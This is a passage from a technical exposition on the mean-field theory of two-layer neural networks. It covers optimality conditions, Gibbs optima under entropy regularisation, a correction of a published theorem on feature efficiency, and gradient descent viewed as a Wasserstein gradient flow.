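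Whether the loss is continuous depends on the activation. With tanh, a unit's contribution u tanh(θ·x) grows only linearly in u, and the bound on the divergence also bounds the average of u², so units with very large weights cannot affect the limit. This argument fails for ReLU, because a share δ of the units with u and ‖θ‖ both of size 1/√δ adds a fixed amount to the output while the divergence stays bounded, even as δ tends to zero. That contribution can vanish in the limit.

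Fang and colleagues (2019) infer a unique optimum directly from strict convexity, without proving that an optimum exists. Mei and colleagues do prove existence, but only for units whose whole contribution is bounded. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that this excludes standard networks, because u h(θ, x) is unbounded in u. They also allow a general penalty r instead of weight decay. The rewriting above still works with g proportional to exp(−r/λ₃), provided r grows fast enough for that function to have a finite integral.

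### How to recognise an optimum

Suppose a small share ε of the units in p gives way to units from another distribution q. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, defines the first variation of the objective as the function V whose averages give the rate of change:

rate of change = ∫ V q dθ du − ∫ V p dθ du.

For the objective without entropy, this function is

V(θ, u) = (1/n) Σᵢ L′(f(xᵢ; p), yᵢ) u h(θ, xᵢ) + (λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)‖θ‖²,

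where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. V depends on p through the current outputs. It acts as the price of a unit at (θ, u), given what the other units already do.

If p is optimal, no q can have a lower average V. The average is lowest when all the units are where V is lowest, so the units of p must already be there. This means that V equals some constant c on the support of p (the weight settings that carry units) and V ≥ c everywhere else. Because the objective is convex, this condition is also sufficient. The objective at q is at least its value at p plus the rate of change towards q, which is never negative when the condition holds. In their 2020 survey, Fang and colleagues write the same condition as an inequality between averages.

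The constant can't be positive, since V(0, 0) = 0 for every p. In Chizat and Bach's version the constant is exactly 0, because the total mass of the distribution can vary, so at the optimum neither adding nor removing a unit can lower the objective.

The gradient of the finite network's objective with respect to the weights of unit j is 1/m times the gradient of V at that unit. Gradient descent therefore stops as soon as the gradient of V is zero at every unit, even if V is lower elsewhere.

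The tanh example, with one input x = 1 and target 0.762, shows the difference. If all units are at (0, 0), the output is 0 and L′ = −1.523, so without weight decay

V(θ, u) = −1.523 u tanh θ.

V is flat at the origin, so gradient descent stays there. But V(1, 1) = −1.16 is less than V(0, 0) = 0, so the point mass at (0, 0) fails the condition. Moving a share t of the units to (1, 1) makes the error 0.58(1 − t)², whose slope at t = 0 is also −1.16.

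With weight decay, the best u for a given θ is 1.523 tanh θ/λ₁, and substituting it gives

V = (λ₂/2)θ² − (2.32/(2λ₁)) tanh² θ.

Since tanh² θ ≤ θ², with near equality for small θ, V is non-negative everywhere exactly when λ₁λ₂ ≥ 2.32. This is the same threshold at which the origin became the best setting for a single unit, and above it no mixture of units does better than the origin.

The condition also shows that the local minimum at θ ≈ 1.47 in the two-example problem is not global. There, the error of 2 on the second example gives V(θ) = 2 tanh(10θ), which is almost exactly 2 at the trapped unit and close to −2 for clearly negative θ.

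### The optimum with entropy

Entropy adds λ₃ ln p, plus a constant, to the first variation. Since ln p tends to −∞ as p tends to 0, no region can be empty at the optimum. Mei and colleagues prove this by moving a share ε of the units into an empty region. The loss and weight decay change by at most a multiple of ε, while the entropy term falls by about λ₃ε ln(1/ε), which is larger when ε is small. The support is therefore the whole space, and V + λ₃ ln p must be constant everywhere. Solving for p gives a Gibbs distribution, the form that statistical physics uses for particles at a fixed temperature:

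p*(θ, u) = (1/Z) exp(−[(λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)‖θ‖² + a(θ)u] / λ₃),

a(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L′(f(xᵢ; p*), yᵢ) h(θ, xᵢ),

where Z makes p* integrate to one. This is Proposition 1 of Fang and colleagues' 2019 paper. The formula is self-consistent, not explicit, because a(θ) depends on the outputs of the network that p* describes. The unknown is smaller than it looks, though. Once the n loss derivatives L′(f(xᵢ; p*), yᵢ) are known, p* is known at every θ and u. Mei and colleagues show for bounded units that the equation has only one solution, so any solution is the optimum.

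Completing the square in u separates the formula into two factors. Given θ, the output weight u is Gaussian with

mean ω(θ) = −a(θ)/λ₁ and variance λ₃/λ₁.

The variance is the same at every θ. What remains is the feature distribution,

ρ(θ) ∝ exp([λ₁ω(θ)² − λ₂‖θ‖²] / (2λ₃)).

Units are densest where the average output weight is large and the input weights are small.

Fang and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in the output and bounded below, with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative (one that changes at a limited rate). The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)) for labels y = ±1, satisfies this. The squared loss does not, because its derivative is unbounded, but Fang and colleagues note that the condition is needed only at outputs whose loss is below a level fixed at the start of training. The feature h must be twice differentiable in θ, grow at most linearly and have bounded first and second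 derivatives, and its mean square over the data must stay below a single bound for all θ. Sigmoid and tanh units meet all these conditions.

A smoothed ReLU violates the last condition unless each feature is divided by its root mean square over the data, as batch normalisation roughly does. Without this condition, a(θ) can grow in proportion to ‖θ‖. If it grows faster than √(λ₁λ₂)‖θ‖ in some direction, ρ has no finite integral and the formula does not define a distribution.

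The Gibbs formula also shows how sharply the optimum stands out. Write Q for the objective with entropy. Convexity of the loss, together with V = −λ₃ ln p* + constant at the optimum, gives

Q(p) − Q(p*) ≥ λ₃ KL(p‖p*)

for every p, an inequality that Chizat proves as one half of an "entropy sandwich". If training with λ₃ = 0.01 ends within 0.001 of the lowest objective, the distribution of units is within a divergence of 0.1 of the optimum, from any start. The guarantee weakens in proportion as λ₃ falls.

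A network with m units can never match p* exactly, because its distribution is concentrated on m points and ∫ p ln p is infinite for such a distribution. Gaussian noise makes each unit's position random, so the comparison is between p* and the distribution of noisy units as the width goes to infinity.

### What stays unique without entropy

When λ₃ = 0 again, an optimum still exists for bounded activations such as tanh with positive weight decay, because the decay keeps the units from escaping to infinity. If the loss is strictly convex in the output, as the squared and logistic losses are, all optimal distributions give the same outputs on the training inputs. If two of them gave different outputs on some training example, their midpoint would have a loss strictly below the average of their losses and a weight decay equal to the average of theirs, so neither would be optimal.

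The agreement need not extend to new inputs, as the earlier case of two features that coincide on the training data showed. Nor does it extend to the distribution itself, even when the function is unique. Take the tanh example with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1. At the optimum the output is about 0.687, so L′ ≈ −0.150 and

V(θ, u) = −0.150 u tanh θ + 0.05u² + 0.05θ².

V has two lowest points, (0.82, 1.01) and (−0.82, −1.01), with the same value of about −0.018. Every division of the units between them satisfies the optimality condition and gives the same function. Adding entropy makes the optimum unique. Flipping the signs of all weights keeps an optimal distribution optimal, so the unique optimum must be unchanged by the flip. As λ₃ tends to 0, half of the units gather near each of the two points.

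V depends on p only through the training outputs, so when the loss is strictly convex, all optimal distributions share the same V and place their units at V's lowest points. This gives a test for uniqueness without entropy. If V has finitely many lowest points, each one has a vector made up of its contributions u h(θ, xᵢ) to the n outputs, followed by a 1. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one set of shares of units can produce the optimal outputs and add up to 1, so the optimal distribution is unique. In the tanh example the two vectors are identical, so the test fails.

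The same lists explain why small optimal networks exist. Suppose an optimal distribution uses more than n + 1 different weight settings. Each list has n + 1 entries, so the lists are linearly dependent, and there are numbers αⱼ, not all zero, with

Σⱼ αⱼ uⱼ h(θⱼ, xᵢ) = 0 for every i, and Σⱼ αⱼ = 0.

Suppose we change the share of each setting j in proportion to αⱼ until the first share reaches zero. The training outputs do not change, and the shares still add up to 1. The weight decay doesn't change either, because at the lowest points of V it equals c minus a fixed linear combination of the contributions. The new distribution is therefore still optimal and uses one fewer setting. Repeating the step leaves at most n + 1 settings. Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets extends the conclusion to optimal distributions over infinitely many settings.

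With one training example the bound is 2, but the tanh example needs only one weight setting. The bound matches the n + 1 units that Bengio and colleagues found for their penalty on absolute output weights. The bound allows weight settings to have unequal shares, but in a finite network of m units each unit has share 1/m. A tanh network of exactly n + 1 units may therefore miss the optimum, though a wider network can come close by using several copies of some units. ReLU networks avoid this problem because rescaling a unit can make up for a wrong share.

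### What entropy costs

With λ₃ > 0 the network minimises a different objective, so its loss plus weight decay is above its minimum. The Gibbs formula gives the size of this gap in the tanh example with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, where finding p* only requires solving for one number, the output.

| Entropy strength λ₃ | Output (target 0.762) | Loss plus weight decay | Standard deviation of u at fixed θ |
|---|---|---|---|
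| 0 | 0.687 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.684 | 0.101 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.173 | 1 |

The output hardly changes, but the units spread out. At λ₃ = 0.1 the random variation in u is as large as the output weight that the best single unit would have, and loss plus weight decay nearly doubles.

For small λ₃ the excess is roughly proportional to λ₃. If V has isolated lowest points and curves upwards in every direction around them, it is approximately quadratic near each one, so the Gibbs distribution is approximately Gaussian there. Each of the d + 1 directions then adds λ₃/2 to the average of V, making the excess about (d + 1)λ₃/2. In the tanh example d = 1, which gives 0.01 at λ₃ = 0.01, as in the table. For a network on 100-pixel images the excess would be about 50λ₃, so λ₃ would have to be below about 0.0002 to keep it under 0.01.

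Mei and colleagues prove a bound of the same order without assuming isolated minima. They take any distribution, blur it with a little Gaussian noise, and compare p* with the result. The blur raises the loss only slightly because the units are smooth, and it puts a lower bound on the entropy. If the units are bounded and all weights have equal weight decay, the loss at p* exceeds the lowest value of loss plus weight decay by at most λ₃ times the number of weights per unit times a constant that depends on the weight decay and the smoothness of the units.

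For squared loss, the mean squared change in the training outputs is also at most the excess, because the loss is quadratic and the first-order change away from the entropy-free optimum is never negative. In the table, the excess at λ₃ = 0.01 is 0.01, which allows the output to change by 0.1, but the actual change is 0.003.

As λ₃ falls to zero, the problem that remains depends on the weight decay. If λ₁ and λ₂ stay fixed, as in the bound of Mei and colleagues, the remaining problem is to minimise loss plus weight decay. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* treats the case where the reference Gaussian stays fixed and only the strength of the divergence falls, so λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ shrink together. The loss then approaches the lowest value it can take without any penalty. In both cases, if the distributions p* converge along some sequence of λ₃ tending to zero,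 their limit is an optimum of the remaining problem.

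## Are the learned features the best ones for the task?

Many feature distributions can compute the same function, so a network could learn a good function with wasteful features. Fang and colleagues (2019) measure this waste by how many units drawn at random from ρ a network needs to compute the function accurately. They claim that training finds nearly the best features by this measure. The claim is right for the optimum without the entropy term when the decay on input weights is weak, but the theorem they base it on is false as stated.

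### The sampling error

Fix the signed weight density μ, and with it the function f. Draw m units independently from ρ and give a unit at θ the output weight ω(θ) = μ(θ)/ρ(θ). The contribution of one unit, ω(θ)h(θ, x), then has mean f(x). The variance of an average of m independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by m, and the variance of one draw is at most its mean square. Averaging over the data gives

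mean squared error ≤ (1/m) ∫ ω² s² ρ dθ ≤ B² V(μ, ρ)/m,

where s(θ)² is the mean square of the feature h(θ, x) over the data, B² is an upper bound on s(θ)² for every θ, and

V(μ, ρ) = ∫ μ²/ρ dθ.

Here V is the mean squared output weight, not the first variation V(θ, u). When B = 1, the bound guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.01 with 1,600 units if V = 16, and with 2,000 units if V = 20. Weight decay on the output weights reduces V, which lowers the bound on the sampling error.

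The exact error is [∫ μ²s²/ρ dθ − F]/m, where F is the mean of f² over the data. Since F does not depend on ρ, leaving it out does not change which distribution is best. In the two-feature problem with μ = (3, 1), s² = ½ for each feature and F = 5, so the error is 5/m with ρ = (½, ½) and 3/m with ρ = (¾, ¼). Leaving out s² can change which distribution is best, because the exact error is lowest when ρ is proportional to |μ|s. This matches the minimiser of V, ρ proportional to |μ|, only if all features have the same mean square.

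V applies only to units drawn at random. Three A units and one B unit, each with output weight 4, compute 3A + B exactly, while four units drawn at random from ρ = (¾, ¼) have a mean squared error of ¾. The units of a trained network are not exactly independent draws, because they influence each other during training. V also measures how efficiently a network can represent f, not how well f predicts new data.

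In a trained network V is easy to compare with its smallest value. If units with the same input weights have the same output weight, then ∫|μ| dθ is the average of |u| over the units, so

V / (smallest V) = (mean of u²) / (mean of |u|)².

The ratio is 1 when all output weights have the same size. If 99 per cent of the units have zero output weight and the rest have equal weights, the ratio is 100.

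### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper concerns the optimum of the objective with entropy. It states that

ω(θ)² = (λ₂/(3λ₁)) ‖θ‖² + constant

for every θ. Corollary 3 concludes that |ω| is nearly constant when λ₂ is much smaller than λ₁, which makes ρ nearly proportional to |μ| and V nearly as small as possible.

The Gibbs formula for the optimum gives a different relation. Taking the logarithm of the feature distribution yields

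λ₁ω(θ)² = λ₂‖θ‖² + 2λ₃ ln ρ(θ) + constant.

The theorem has an extra factor of 1/3 and no logarithm.

The theorem cannot be right, because it fails for tanh units. At θ = 0 a tanh unit's feature is zero on every input, so its average output weight ω(0) is zero and the constant in the theorem must be 0. The theorem then requires |ω| to grow in proportion to ‖θ‖ without limit. But ω(θ) is −1/λ₁ times an average of the loss derivative multiplied by the feature, and both factors are bounded, so |ω| is bounded. The paper's appendix derives such a bound a few lines before the formula that violates it.

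Dividing each feature by its root mean square, as Fang and colleagues propose for unbounded activations, does not remove the conflict. Flipping the sign of θ flips the sign of a tanh feature and therefore of ω. With two or more inputs, θ can move continuously to −θ without changing length, and ω must pass through zero on the way. The theorem requires |ω| to be constant along that path, so ω would have to be zero everywhere.

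The proof writes down the optimality condition for ρ and then substitutes the Gibbs formula for ρ into it. It contains two slips. When it splits the entropy into a part for θ and a part for u, it halves both parts. When it copies the Gibbs formula, it puts a minus sign in front of λ₁ω² where there should be a plus. After the substitution the appendix has

−(3λ₁/4)ω² + (λ₂/4)‖θ‖² + constant = 0,

which is where the 1/3 comes from. With both slips corrected, every term that depends on θ cancels, because the optimality condition and the Gibbs formula are the same equation. The substitution therefore cannot produce a new relation between ω and θ. (The corollary also loses a square root, because |μ|/ρ equals |ω|, not ω².)

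### What remains true

Without entropy, something close to the claim holds. The optimal ρ is then the cheapest one for its μ, and rearranging the earlier formula for the cheapest distribution gives

λ₁ω(θ)² = λ₂‖θ‖² + c

at every θ that carries units, with the same constant c ≥ 0. The coefficient of ‖θ‖² is λ₂/λ₁, three times the one in the theorem. Fang and colleagues, in their paper on deep networks, derive a relation of the same form for another regulariser, with no factor of 1/3 and no logarithm. The output weights are then nearly equal in size if λ₂‖θ‖² is much smaller than c for all the units.

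This condition does not always hold. A single weight-decay setting for the whole network makes λ₁ and λ₂ equal. Fang and colleagues call the assumption λ₂ ≪ λ₁ relatively weak because both penalties are small compared with the loss, but that does not determine their ratio. In the tanh example with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, λ₂θ² is about 0.067 and c is about 0.035, so the penalty on the input weight accounts for about two thirds of λ₁ω².

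The claim is exact when λ₂ = 0 and the input weights lie in a bounded set without edges, such as the unit sphere. Wang and colleagues prove that the feature distributions that minimise the objective J(ρ) are precisely |μ|/∫|μ| dθ, where μ is an optimal signed weight density. The optimal μ also has the smallest total weight of all those that produce the same training outputs, since otherwise the penalty could be lower at the same loss. No other network with these training outputs has a lower V, so the features are optimal across all such networks, not only for one fixed μ.

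Entropy moves ρ away from |μ|. In the two-feature problem with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0, the ratio of the two shares is exp(λ₁(ω_A² − ω_B²)/(2λ₃)) by the Gibbs formula, and solving for the shares gives:

| Entropy strength λ₃ | Share of units on A | Share of ∫\|μ\| dθ on A | V above its smallest value for this μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 7% |

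The features stay close to the best ones as long as λ₃ is small compared with λ₁ω², which is about 1.1 here.

Corollary 3 takes λ₂ to zero while λ₃ stays fixed, but its claim fails in that limit. The average output weight ω is bounded, so by the Gibbs formula ρ stays below a fixed multiple of a Gaussian density with variance λ₃/λ₂ in each coordinate. As λ₂ falls, the Gaussian spreads out without limit and the share of units in any bounded region tends to zero. The claim requires λ₃ to go to zero first and λ₂ to become small afterwards.

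ReLU units are an exception even without entropy, because with weight decay on both layers every split of the units between two directions has the same penalty. In the earlier example with μ = (3, 1) on the unit sphere, if a share r of the units takes the first direction, V measured on the sphere is 9/r + 1/(1 − r). Its minimum is 16, at r = ¾, but at r = 0.01 it is about 901. A ReLU network can therefore reach the global optimum with features that are more than fifty times worse than the best ones by Fang and colleagues' measure.

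These results describe the optimum but don't show that gradient descent reaches it. Barboni and colleagues prove that it does when the output weights adjust instantly to the current features, the regularisation is zero, and exactly one μ generates the target. The loss is then always zero, and training the input weights lowers V directly. Units move from regions where ρ is above |μ|/∫|μ| dθ to regions where ρ is below it, and the difference shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes infinitely many units and a bounded set of input weights.

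Training a single unit is harder. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a unit added to a network of m units and trained on the full data distribution. The new unit converges to the best input weights, but only after a delay proportional to m. It can also get stuck in local minima away from the best weights. The theorem avoids these minima by assuming a suitable starting point, which requires an input dimension of at least order m².

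### How much worse are random features?

The natural comparison is with random features, where the input weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the output weights. Fang and colleagues give an example with a single input weight. The density μ consists of two boxes, centred at θ = 1 and θ = −1, each of width 2a and height 1/(2a), with a between 0 and 1. They state that the best V is 1. But each box has area 1, so ∫|μ| dθ = 2 and the best V is 4. (Boxes of height 1/(4a) would give 1.)

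If ρ is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ, then

V = (√(2π) σ/(2a²)) ∫ exp(θ²/(2σ²)) dθ, with θ running from 1 − a to 1 + a.

The integrand is convex, so its average over the box is at least its value at the centre. This gives

V ≥ (√(2π)/a) σ exp(1/(2σ²)) ≥ 4.13/a,

where the last step uses the smallest value of σ exp(1/(2σ²)), reached at σ = 1. The paper prints the same bound, although its derivation is faulty. It counts only half of each box, which halves the result, and evaluates the exponential at θ = 2 instead of θ = 1, which doubles it.

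For a = 0.1 the best V is 4, while every centred Gaussian has a V of at least 41. With B = 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 400 units drawn from the best distribution and more than 4,100 from any such Gaussian. The best distribution's advantage grows as the boxes narrow and shrinks as a approaches 1, where the best centred Gaussian (σ ≈ 1.35) has a V of about 5.2, nearly 30 per cent above the best value of 4.

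But the comparison holds μ fixed, and a different μ may compute the same function with a smaller V. The two-box target, which Fang and colleagues call "hard", is trivial for sigmoid and tanh units. The outputs of sigmoid units at θ and −θ add up to 1 on every input, so the two boxes compute the constant function 1. A network that draws θ from any centred Gaussian and sets every output weight to 2 computes the same constant, with V = 4. For tanh units the two boxes cancel and the function is zero. So for these activations, the example shows that Gaussian features need a large V for one particular μ, but not that they need a large V for the function.

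Problems with high-dimensional inputs provide better evidence. A 2020 survey by Fang and colleagues cites a proof that random features cannot learn even a single ReLU unit unless their number grows exponentially with the input dimension d. It also cites a result that, for one data distribution, a two-layer network with weight decay can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, while every kernel method needs at least on the order of d². The second result concerns prediction on new data, which V does not measure.

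### The repopulation and pruning experiments

In the main experiment of the 2019 paper, Fang and colleagues trained networks of 100 tanh units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then fitted a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that here learns to turn a unit's random starting weights into plausible trained ones. They used it to generate the input weights of a new network with only 10 units, froze those weights, and trained the output weights. On both datasets, the training loss and test error were lower than with 10 units whose input weights came from a Gaussian. When they instead used generated weights as the starting point for a 100-unit network and trained both layers, the loss and test error were lower in every epoch (pass through the data) than with a Gaussian start.

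The 2020 survey repeats the experiment with a generative model fitted to the weights of 1,000 separately trained networks of 100 units each. With 1,000 units on MNIST, the generated features again did better than Gaussian ones.

These results show that training improves the features, which practitioners already knew in 2019. They test the theorem only weakly, because any theory in which the input weights move would predict that trained features beat random ones, whether or not ρ is close to |μ|. The comparison also lacks a 10-unit network trained in full, so it does not show whether drawing units from a wide network's feature distribution is better than training a small network directly.

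An experiment in the appendix comes closer to the theorem because it measures V. Fang and colleagues took 1,000 units with normalised features, with either trained or random input weights, and computed the sum of the squared output weights. They used MNIST and a synthetic classification task with 100 inputs, of which only 4 carried independent information. On both tasks the sum was much lower for the trained features, and the trained network was more accurate (98.3 against 93.0 per cent on MNIST, 81.6 against 77.8 on the synthetic task). The output weights also varied little in size with trained features, but many were close to zero with random features on the synthetic task. If ρ is proportional to |μ|, the output weights should be nearly equal in size, so this is the most relevant evidence in the paper. However, both tasks were easy, and were chosen because random features could also reach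 a reasonable accuracy on them.

In the pruning experiment, Fang and colleagues trained networks of 10,000 units with strong weight decay on the input weights, and most units ended up with negligible output weights. They then selected 10 units, either uniformly at random or with probability proportional to the size of the output weight, and retrained the output layer. Sampling by output weight gave clearly better results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the synthetic data.

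These idle units match the surplus that the entropy-free optimum can leave at θ = 0 when λ₂ is large. In such a network, ρ is far from proportional to |μ|, and selecting units by output weight is a manual correction for this mismatch. The pruning experiment is therefore good evidence that importance weighting works. It also shows that training alone does not always produce near-optimal features, a limit that Fang and colleagues acknowledge when they say λ₂ should be small.

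In the 2020 survey, Fang and colleagues describe another reason for idle units. They trained networks of different widths to imitate a fixed network of four sigmoid units. A network of four units got stuck in a local minimum, while wide networks learned the function but left many units with very small output weights. Adding Gaussian noise during training greatly reduced the number of these idle units. They attribute the idle units to the fact that the objective is not strictly convex without an entropy term, so many distributions can be equally good.

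In the paper on deep networks, Fang and colleagues directly tested the entropy-free relation between output and input weights, which has no logarithm. They trained networks with four hidden layers on a one-dimensional regression task and on mini-ImageNet, a dataset of photographs. For a sample of units in each layer, they plotted the squared size of the outgoing weights against the penalty on the incoming weights. The two were roughly linearly related, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging, but a scatter plot is a loose test, and the networks used a special regulariser instead of ordinary weight decay.

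### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over a small batch of examples. Earlier work argued that it helps by making optimisation easier. Fang and colleagues offer another explanation. If a layer divides each feature by its root mean square s(θ), then B = 1 for every θ. They say this reduces the sampling error, so fewer units can represent the target.

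Rescaling alone cannot have this effect. Dividing a feature by s(θ) and multiplying its output weight by s(θ) leaves every unit's contribution unchanged, so the sampling error of a given network stays the same. But rescaling changes the weight decay penalty on the output weights to ∫ μ²s²/ρ dθ, which is exactly the part of the sampling error that depends on ρ.

Suppose feature A has s = 1, feature B has s = 3, and the function is 3A + B. Without normalisation, ρ = (¾, ¼) minimises the penalty, and ∫ μ²s²/ρ is 9/0.75 + 9/0.25 = 48. With normalisation, the minimiser is ρ = (½, ½), and the integral is 36. By the bound, a quarter fewer units then suffice for the same accuracy. Fang and colleagues note that a penalty on u that depends on θ might have the same effect, and the calculation confirms that (λ₁/2)u²s(θ)² would do so exactly.

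Normalisation helps even more with ReLU units. The normalised feature does not depend on the length of θ, so the input weights can shrink until their penalty is negligible without changing the function. The penalty on the output weights then determines how the units divide, so good and bad splits no longer tie.

The explanation fits an idealised version of batch normalisation better than the one in common use. The standard form usually rescales the input to the activation instead of its output. It also subtracts the mean and then applies a trainable scale and shift. If the layer comes after the activation, the trainable scale can replace a large output weight. The penalty then no longer tracks the sampling error unless weight decay also covers the scale. Fang and colleagues left out the scale and shift when they measured V, and they did not compare networks trained with and without normalisation.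 They give a reason why normalised features could be more efficient, but no evidence that this is why batch normalisation helps in practice.

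## Why can gradient descent fail on an objective that is convex over distributions?

Convexity in p means that mixing in units from a better network lowers the objective, but gradient descent can only move existing units in small steps. The objective can rise along the path those units would have to take to form the better network, even though it falls along the mixture path.

### Two paths between the same two networks

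The two-example problem, with output weights fixed at 1, shows the difference. A unit at θ ≈ 1.47 is trapped with an average squared error of 2.0, and a unit at θ = −0.1 has an error of 0.53. The table compares two ways of getting from one network to the other.

| Fraction of the way, t | Mixture: a share t of the units is at −0.1, the rest at 1.47 | Movement: all units are at 1.47 − 1.57t |
|---|---|---|
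| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The objective falls almost all the way along the mixture path, but along the movement path it rises before it falls. Gradient descent can only move units, so it cannot follow the mixture path. Mei and colleagues compare the units to particles of a gas. If the particles occupy two separate regions and none crosses the gap, the share in each region cannot change, even if moving some across would lower the objective. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) makes the same point by saying that the parameters do not "teleport".

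### From gradient descent to a moving distribution

Write z = (θ, u) for all the weights of one unit. Since the gradient of the objective with respect to unit j's weights is (1/m)∇V(zⱼ), where V is the first variation, a gradient step of size ηm changes the unit to

zⱼ − ηm · (1/m)∇V(zⱼ) = zⱼ − η∇V(zⱼ).

The factor m cancels the 1/m. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, scale the step size in the same way. If each step counts as η units of time and η shrinks to zero, the steps become a continuous motion:

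dzⱼ/dt = −∇V(zⱼ).

The velocity depends on where the unit is and on the current distribution p, but not on the unit's number j. The distribution therefore determines its own evolution. To find the equation for it, take any smooth function φ(z) that vanishes far from the origin and follow its average over the units:

d/dt ∫ φ p dz = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇φ(zⱼ) · dzⱼ/dt = −∫ ∇φ · ∇V p dz.

If p is a density, integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to p∇V. Since φ is arbitrary, the result is the continuity equation:

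∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇V).

The divergence ∇· measures the net flow out of a point. Units flow with current −p∇V, and the density at a point changes only through this flow, because the equation has no term that creates or removes units. The current is zero wherever there are no units. A finite network satisfies the integrated form of the equation exactly.

Mathematicians call this evolution a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance W₂ between two populations is the smallest root-mean-square distance that units must travel to turn one population into the other. For small η, each step of the flow goes from p approximately to the population q that minimises

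Q(q) + W₂(p, q)²/(2η).

This formula shows why jumps do not occur. Suppose a small share s of the units jumps a distance D to a place where V is lower by Δ. The objective falls by about sΔ and the distance term rises by sD²/(2η), so the jump lowers their sum only if Δ exceeds D²/(2η). In the two-example problem, the jump from 1.47 to −0.1 has Δ ≈ 3.5 and D ≈ 1.57, so it lowers the sum only if η is above about 0.35. As η tends to zero, only short moves can lower the sum, and the best one is the gradient step, −η∇V.

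Chizat and Bach proved that the motion of m units converges to this flow as m grows, if the starting distributions converge. Their theorem requires at least the starting output weights to be bounded, so it doesn't cover the usual Gaussian initialisation. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) removes this restriction for training without weight decay.

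### How fast the objective falls

The chain rule gives the rate at which the objective changes as the units move:

dQ/dt = Σⱼ (1/m)∇V(zⱼ) · (−∇V(zⱼ)) = −(1/m) Σⱼ ‖∇V(zⱼ)‖²,

or, for a general distribution,

dQ/dt = −∫ ‖∇V‖² p dz.

The objective falls at a rate equal to the average squared gradient of the first variation, so it never rises. Fang and colleagues derive this formula, the dissipation identity, from the continuity equation in their 2020 survey.

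In the tanh example without weight decay, the error falls at a rate of 0.41 when all units are at (0.5, 0.5), 0.045 when they are at (0.1, 0.1), and zero when they are at (0, 0). Near (0, 0), dθ/dt ≈ 1.52u and du/dt ≈ 1.52θ, so the sum θ + u grows in proportion to e^(1.52t). Starting ten times closer to the origin therefore delays the fall in error by about 1.5 units of time. Mei and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained 800 ReLU units on inputs with 320 coordinates, where the error became very small only after long flat stretches.

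The objective is bounded below, so it can fall by only a finite amount in total, and the average squared gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero as training goes on. Fang and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a global minimum.

### Where the flow can stop

The flow stops at p when p is stationary, meaning that

∇V(z) = 0 at every z that carries units.

A stationary distribution need not be optimal, because optimality also requires V to have the same value at every point where there are units and to be no lower anywhere else. At a stationary distribution, V may be much lower where there are no units, or it may differ between separate groups of units.

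In the tanh example, the gradient of V is zero at the origin, so if all units start at (0, 0), they never move, even in the infinite-width limit.

Gradient descent can also fail when the units start out distinct. Suppose there is one training example, with target 1, and all output weights are fixed at 1. Suppose also that the feature h(θ) has two peaks, of heights ½ and 1, separated by a valley where h is 0. If a share t of the units sits on the higher peak and the rest on the lower one, the output is ½(1 + t) and the squared error is ¼(1 − t)². Every split is stationary, because h is flat at both peaks, but only t = 1 is optimal. During training the output is below 1, so V is a negative multiple of h and each unit moves up the peak on its own side of the valley. If half the units start on each side, half end up on the lower peak and the error ends at 1/16, even with infinitely many units.

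Mei and colleagues prove that if V curves upwards in every direction at a stationary point mass, every population that starts close enough converges to it exponentially fast, even if V is lower elsewhere.

They also produced the failure in an experiment on separating two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean but different spreads. The network had 800 units, 320 input coordinates, no trainable output weights and a non-monotone activation that dipped before it rose. Training from Gaussian starting weights at two different scales led to two different limits, one with a small error and the other with a large one, and the continuity equation predicted both. The starting weights were less spread out than they may seem. They pointed in random directions, but at each scale they had nearly the same length, because the length of a random Gaussian vector in 320 dimensions varies by only about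 4 per cent.

### Convexity along moving units

Convexity would rule out these failures if it held along paths that units can travel. Pair the units of a population p₀ with those of p₁ so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible, and let each unit move to its partner in a straight line at constant speed. If pₜ is the population at time t, the objective is displacement convex when

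Q(pₜ) ≤ (1 − t)Q(p₀) + tQ(p₁)

for all such paths. The mathematician Robert McCann introduced the idea in 1997 for interacting gases. If Q has this property and p₁ is better than p₀, moving the units towards p₁ lowers the objective immediately. ∇V then cannot be zero at every unit of p₀, so every stationary population is optimal.

Neural network objectives are rarely displacement convex. If all units of p₀ have the same weights and all units of p₁ share a different set of weights, the displacement path between them moves all the units together. Displacement convexity therefore requires the objective of a single unit to be convex in its weights, which is false for a tanh unit.

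According to *Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (2026), an average ∫ r(z) p dz is displacement convex exactly when the function r is convex. Weight decay meets this condition, so the obstacle is the loss. *Linear convergence of proximal descent schemes on the Wasserstein space* (2024) notes that the loss of a smooth two-layer network is convex along mixtures but not along moving units, and *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020) reports the same failure for ReLU units. *Accelerating optimization over the space of probability measures* (2023) recovers some convexity for a relaxed ReLU problem, but only locally, along paths on which the output changes linearly. The difficulty is not specific to neural networks, since losses that measure the distance to a fixed target distribution are rarely displacement convex, according to *Optimal Transport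 for Machine Learners* (2025).

### Bump-shaped units and a concave target

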